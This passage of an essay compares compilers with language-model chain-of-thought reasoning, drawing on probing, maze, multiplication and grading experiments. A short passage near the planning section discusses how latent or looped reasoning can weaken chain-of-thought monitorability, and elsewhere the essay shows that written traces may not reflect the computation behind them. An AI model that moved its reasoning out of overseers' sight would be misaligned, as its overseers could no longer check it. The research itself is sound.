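*Superoptimisers* search much more widely. The first, which Massalin described in 1987, looked for the shortest machine-code program that did a given job. It tried every program with one instruction, then every program with two, and so on, running each on test inputs and discarding those that gave wrong outputs.

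One job was to return 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. Most programmers would write two tests and two jumps. Massalin's program found a version with four instructions and no jumps, which uses the processor's carry bit, a record of whether the last sum overflowed:

| Instruction | 7 | 0 | −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the number. The carry becomes 1 if the number was negative. | carry 0 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
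| Set `r` to minus the carry. | `r` = 0 | `r` = 0 | `r` = −1 |
| Subtract the doubled number and the carry from 0. The carry becomes 1 unless both were 0. | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Double `r` and add the carry. | `r` = 1 | `r` = 0 | `r` = −1 |

If a programmer had come up with this, we would assume they had thought hard about it. They would probably have started by doubling for a reason, such as to move the sign into the carry. The superoptimiser tried doubling because it was trying every program in order of length. It also had a fixed goal, matching the original function's outputs, and a fixed measure, length. It could stop at the first program that worked because it had already ruled out all the shorter ones.

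Deliberation is possible even with a fixed goal and a fixed measure. A chess player deliberates about how to win without asking whether winning is worthwhile. But people can usually also question the task itself, and compilers barely can. Clang warns about `if (x = 5)`, which sets `x` to 5, because its developers foresaw that programmers who write this usually mean `x == 5`. But if a comment above `f` reads "number of legs on y insects", the compiler discards the comment and multiplies by 8 without a warning. A good language model may flag the 8 as a possible mistake for 6.

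### The limits of a single forward pass

A compiler can repeat a loop as often as a program requires, but a language model's forward pass can't run longer on a harder problem.

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 1. The ball moves to position 2, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and returns to 1. You can follow this easily by going through the swaps in order, but a transformer has to handle the whole list in a fixed number of layers.

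Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this limit restricts a transformer that answers immediately to problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, following the ball through arbitrarily many swaps isn't in this class, so any such transformer will fail on some sufficiently long lists.

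Writing out steps removes the difficulty. If the model writes "2, 5, 5, 1" as it goes, each forward pass only has to combine the last position with the next swap. How much writing helps depends on how many steps the model can write for an input of length $n$:

| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Solve at most slightly harder problems, and still not find out whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another |
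| Proportional to $n$ | Follow the ball, or simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input item by item |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$ | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To find out which symbol is at the current place on the tape, attention looks up the last token that recorded writing there. A Turing machine's $t(n)$ steps therefore need only $t(n)$ tokens:

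$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)),$$

where the left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the right side is the set that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens first. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network, and it shows only that suitable weights exist. Training might not find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that a chain of thought lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers as they grow.

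These theorems explain why a chain of thought can help, but they apply equally to calculations that nobody would call deliberation. Some transformer could run a C compiler if it wrote out enough intermediate steps. Compilers themselves have always been able to run longer on harder problems.

### Whether the model uses what it writes

A model that can use its written steps might still not use them. It could compute the answer while processing the question, then write plausible steps because solutions usually include them.

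To test this, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models problems like this one:

```
A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?
```

Following three worked examples, the models wrote that B is 5, then that A is 1 + 5, then that A is 6. At each point, Kudo and colleagues used probes to try to read the values of A and B from the network's internal states. Before a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 started writing, the best probe identified A correctly only 17.9% of the time, not much better than guessing a digit, and B, which takes only one addition, 50.5% of the time. Once the model was writing, probes identified both values more than 97% of the time, though A became readable only as the model wrote the last equation.

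When Kudo and colleagues added an equation that the answer didn't depend on, such as C = 4 + 5, the probes never predicted C well. The model apparently didn't calculate it, much as a compiler drops a value that nothing uses.

Kudo and colleagues then copied internal states from a run on a different problem. Copying states from the written steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while copying states from the question had little effect. Each step depended mostly on the most recent equation that contained the number it needed. So for these problems the model computed the answer as it wrote. The problems are very simple, though, and were chosen because they need several steps. If a model can answer from memory, its answer may well be fixed before it writes anything.

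Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, changed the written numbers themselves. They trained a small model to do long multiplication, and it worked out 8493 × 7 digit by digit:

```
3 × 7     = 21   write 1, carry 2
9 × 7 + 2 = 65   write 5, carry 6
4 × 7 + 6 = 34   write 4, carry 3
8 × 7 + 3 = 59   write 59
```

This gives 59451. When the first carry was changed from 2 to 4, the model continued from the altered number and got 59471, the result that follows from that carry. This is the same test as changing the 6 to a 4 in the compiler's intermediate representation. The model passed it here, but when multiplying by 1, it often copied the other number regardless of the carries.

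Zhu and colleagues also found that the model stayed just as accurate when they deleted all the words from the written steps, leaving only numbers and symbols. Even replacing each intermediate number with a single vector barely changed its accuracy on multiplication. The model needed somewhere to store its intermediate results, and it could do this without writing sentences.

### Mazes and irrelevant steps

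In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) report a result that counts against treating a chain of thought as a record of deliberation. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some learned only from mazes and their solutions, while others also learned to write out a search before giving the solution.

The search was A\*, a standard algorithm from the 1960s. It keeps a list of squares that it could explore next, and gives each one a score

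$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the number of steps taken to get there and $h$ is the distance still to go, ignoring walls. It always explores the square with the lowest score, so it can drop one route and return to another that now looks better. A written trace of A\* is therefore a record of comparing alternatives, and a program can check every line of it.

For a third group of models, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the search through some other maze. After 500,000 training examples, the three models did as follows on 1,000 new mazes of the same type:

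| What the model learned from | Mazes solved | Valid traces among the solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | none written |
| Correct traces and solutions | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Traces of other mazes and correct solutions | 83.3% | 0% |

The irrelevant traces helped as much as the correct ones, and on some unfamiliar mazes they helped more. Among models trained on mazes with loops, the one trained with shuffled traces solved 95.4% of cave-like mazes, a type it hadn't seen in training, while the one trained with correct traces solved 62.1%.

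Reinforcement learning didn't make the traces more valid either. It raised the share of mazes that one model solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that correct answers often follow invalid steps in school mathematics too, particularly on harder problems.

The model with shuffled traces wrote down a search through a different maze, so it must have found its path by some other computation in its forward passes. It is less clear why the irrelevant text helped so much. The extra tokens may have given the network more places to store results that it never wrote down.

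This shows that written steps can improve a model's answers without being the steps that lead to them, but not that this usually happens. In the shuffled training data, the traces contained nothing useful about their mazes, so relying on them would not have helped the model. In long multiplication, each carry helps to predict the next digit, and the model used it. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-weight language model on the mazes, but they again used irrelevant traces.

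### State and explanation

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) offer a way to make sense of both results in *State over Tokens*. They ask you to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while your memory is wiped every ten seconds. Before each wipe you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down partial results, not everything you did to get them, and you might use abbreviations that nobody else understood, so someone reading the board afterwards could easily misunderstand it.

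They argue that a language model is in a similar position, because only the text passes from one step to the next. In practice, software saves some intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but the model could recompute them from the text. On this view the text is the *state* of a computation, meaning the information the computation needs to continue. It doesn't have to explain how the computation got there.

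Their example is a program that produces the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To calculate 42, the program needs all the earlier numbers:

$$1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1 = 42.$$

But if you saw only "1, 1, 2, 5, 14", you couldn't tell that this was the method. The program could also add 10 to every number it stored and subtract 10 before using the number. The list would then begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and anyone who took it at face value would misinterpret it.

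Kudo and colleagues call their models' written steps faithful, and Levy and colleagues say such steps are not a faithful explanation, but the two claims are compatible. Kudo and colleagues showed that the answer depends on the written steps, as 42 depends on 14. Levy and colleagues deny that the steps describe how the model got from one step to the next.

A compiler's intermediate representation also records the state of a computation rather than explaining it. After constant folding, it contains a 6 but no record that the 6 came from 2 × 3. LLVM's developers have published what each instruction in its intermediate representation means, but nobody has done that for a chain of thought. A reasonable first guess is that the words have their ordinary English meanings. Levy and colleagues accept that training on so much ordinary text may incline models to use words this way, and in the multiplication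 experiment a written 4 did function as the number 4.

None of this is evidence against deliberation. The person at the whiteboard is clearly reasoning, even if the board is full of private abbreviations. But it does mean that we can't tell from a transcript whether a model considered alternatives.

### Planning ahead

Some of the best evidence that models represent alternatives comes from looking inside them. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the capital of Texas also studied how it writes rhyming couplets. When they gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

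Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude wrote the first word of the second line, so it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Claude had therefore represented two possible endings and built the line to reach one of them. The experiment doesn't show that it compared their merits, since the unit for "rabbit" may just have been more active.

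In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found something closer to comparing moves in the transformer that the chess program Leela uses to suggest moves. They switched off Leela's usual search through future positions, so the network had to choose a move in a single forward pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could identify the move the network should make two turns later from its internal states, with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the network's representation of where that later move would land made it much worse at choosing the current move. The network apparently chose moves partly for the later moves they would make possible.

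Leela's network isn't a language model, and ordinary chess programs have looked ahead for decades by trying out moves one at a time. Leela's network is new in that it learned some of this look-ahead in training, without anyone programming it in.

Neither network wrote its plan down. Some language models are also built to do much of their intermediate work in vectors instead of words. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied small models that feed six vectors back into the network before answering. In one test problem, Carmen does three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find the total time. When the models got such problems right, the researchers could read the expected steps (30, 40 and 70 here) from the vectors 71% to 93% of the time. On logic puzzles, the models often gave the same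 answer without using the vectors.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites news reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its input through some of the same layers several times. That would let it take more steps in a row before producing a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the worry that this will make such models harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that better pretraining and some design changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down.

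### Changing course

Revision is easier to see in a transcript, because reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me try something else". In 2025 DeepSeek highlighted a passage in which its R1 model stopped partway through some algebra, wrote of an "aha moment" and started again.

Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to treating phrases such as "aha" and "wait" as signs of insight. People wrote these words in the training text, so a model can produce them whether or not anything has changed. Valmeekam and colleagues compare readers who find meaning in them to people looking at inkblots.

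It is better to look at what the model does after "wait", and whether it helps. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues did this in 2025 with Countdown, a game in which you combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, you can make 32 from 3, 4, 25 and 30:

$$(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4 = 32.$$

Finding a solution usually takes a few failed attempts. After the same reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and a Llama model of the same size only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results and go back when an attempt failed, and Llama mostly didn't. When Llama was first trained on examples of checking and backtracking, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Replacing the steps in the examples with meaningless filler of the same length didn't work.

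The last result differs from the one for mazes, where irrelevant steps were as good as correct ones. In Countdown, a model that writes down a failed attempt can use that record to avoid repeating it.

Models are not as good at deciding when to stop. In the maze experiments, the length of a model's trace barely correlated with how long A\* took on the same maze, except on mazes like those the model had trained on. Many traces reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a solution. Models can also stop too soon. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that they could make a model continue by adding "Wait" to its text when it was about to finish. In one case, the model was about to stop after counting two r's in "raspberry", but when the researchers added the word, it checked again and corrected its answer to three.

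### Judging a faulty solution

Someone who deliberates well also has to tell a good argument from a bad one. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this by taking correct solutions to mathematics problems and making the reasoning flawed without changing the final answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, replaced the argument with a circular one, or removed from the question a fact that the solution relied on. Nine reasoning models then graded the results, with instructions to deduct marks for flawed reasoning even if the answer was right.

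All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they were much worse at noticing the flaws in the spoiled solutions. OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25.2% of these solutions, GPT-5 marked down 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model marked down at least 97%.

The researchers also tested 195 people on the easier problems. The participants solved 80.8% of them and correctly marked down 74.5% of the spoiled solutions, a much smaller gap. But they did no better than chance when a step was missing, and some of the flaws are debatable. In one question, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The supposedly circular solution uses an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also shows that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which was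 too generous, though a human teacher might have given some credit.

Sun and colleagues think that models often work out the answer themselves and then approve any solution that reaches it. In four models with public weights, they took spoiled solutions that the model had approved and replaced the model's internal representation of the final answer with that of a wrong answer. The verdict changed to "invalid" in 52% to 86% of cases, and the models also criticised reasoning that they had previously accepted. The changed verdicts show how much the original approval depended on the answer, though they aren't mistakes in themselves, since a good grader would also reject a wrong answer.

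This is a weakness in how models check arguments, and it may also affect how they check their own. But a system can check steps well without deliberating. The proof checker Lean would reject any argument with a missing step, but it doesn't consider what else the author could have tried.

The questions with a missing fact also test whether a model can question its task. If you delete the sentence saying that Jeff has 60 vehicles, the right response is that the number of trucks can't be determined. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than most of the others on such questions, so at least some models can recognise an impossible task, though not reliably.

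### Both machines compared

Compilers have the first four parts of deliberation in a narrow form, because programmers decided in advance which alternatives a compiler would consider, how it would compare them and when it would stop. To deny that compilers deliberate, you have to argue that this narrowness matters. That is a reasonable way to defend the deflationary argument's first premise, that compilers don't reason. But it weakens the second premise, that models and compilers are alike in every relevant respect, because a language model can propose approaches that nobody listed for it and object to a question that nobody foresaw.

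| Part of deliberation | Compiler | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results that later steps use | Every later stage uses the intermediate representation. | In arithmetic, changing a written number usually changes what follows. In mazes, irrelevant steps helped as much as correct ones. |
| Alternatives | Register allocators and superoptimisers compare options by a measure that programmers chose. | Claude represented two possible rhymes before writing a line. Reasoning models also write out and compare approaches of their own. |
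| Revision | An allocator can take back a register that it has assigned. | Models go back after failed attempts, and in Countdown this made them more accurate. The word "wait" alone proves little. |
| Stopping | It stops when its rules have nothing left to do, or when a search succeeds. | It ends its own chain of thought, but sometimes too early and sometimes not until it runs out of space. |
| Questioning the task | It gives warnings about mistakes that its developers foresaw. | It can object to mistakes that nobody foresaw, but it often accepts a faulty argument or question. |
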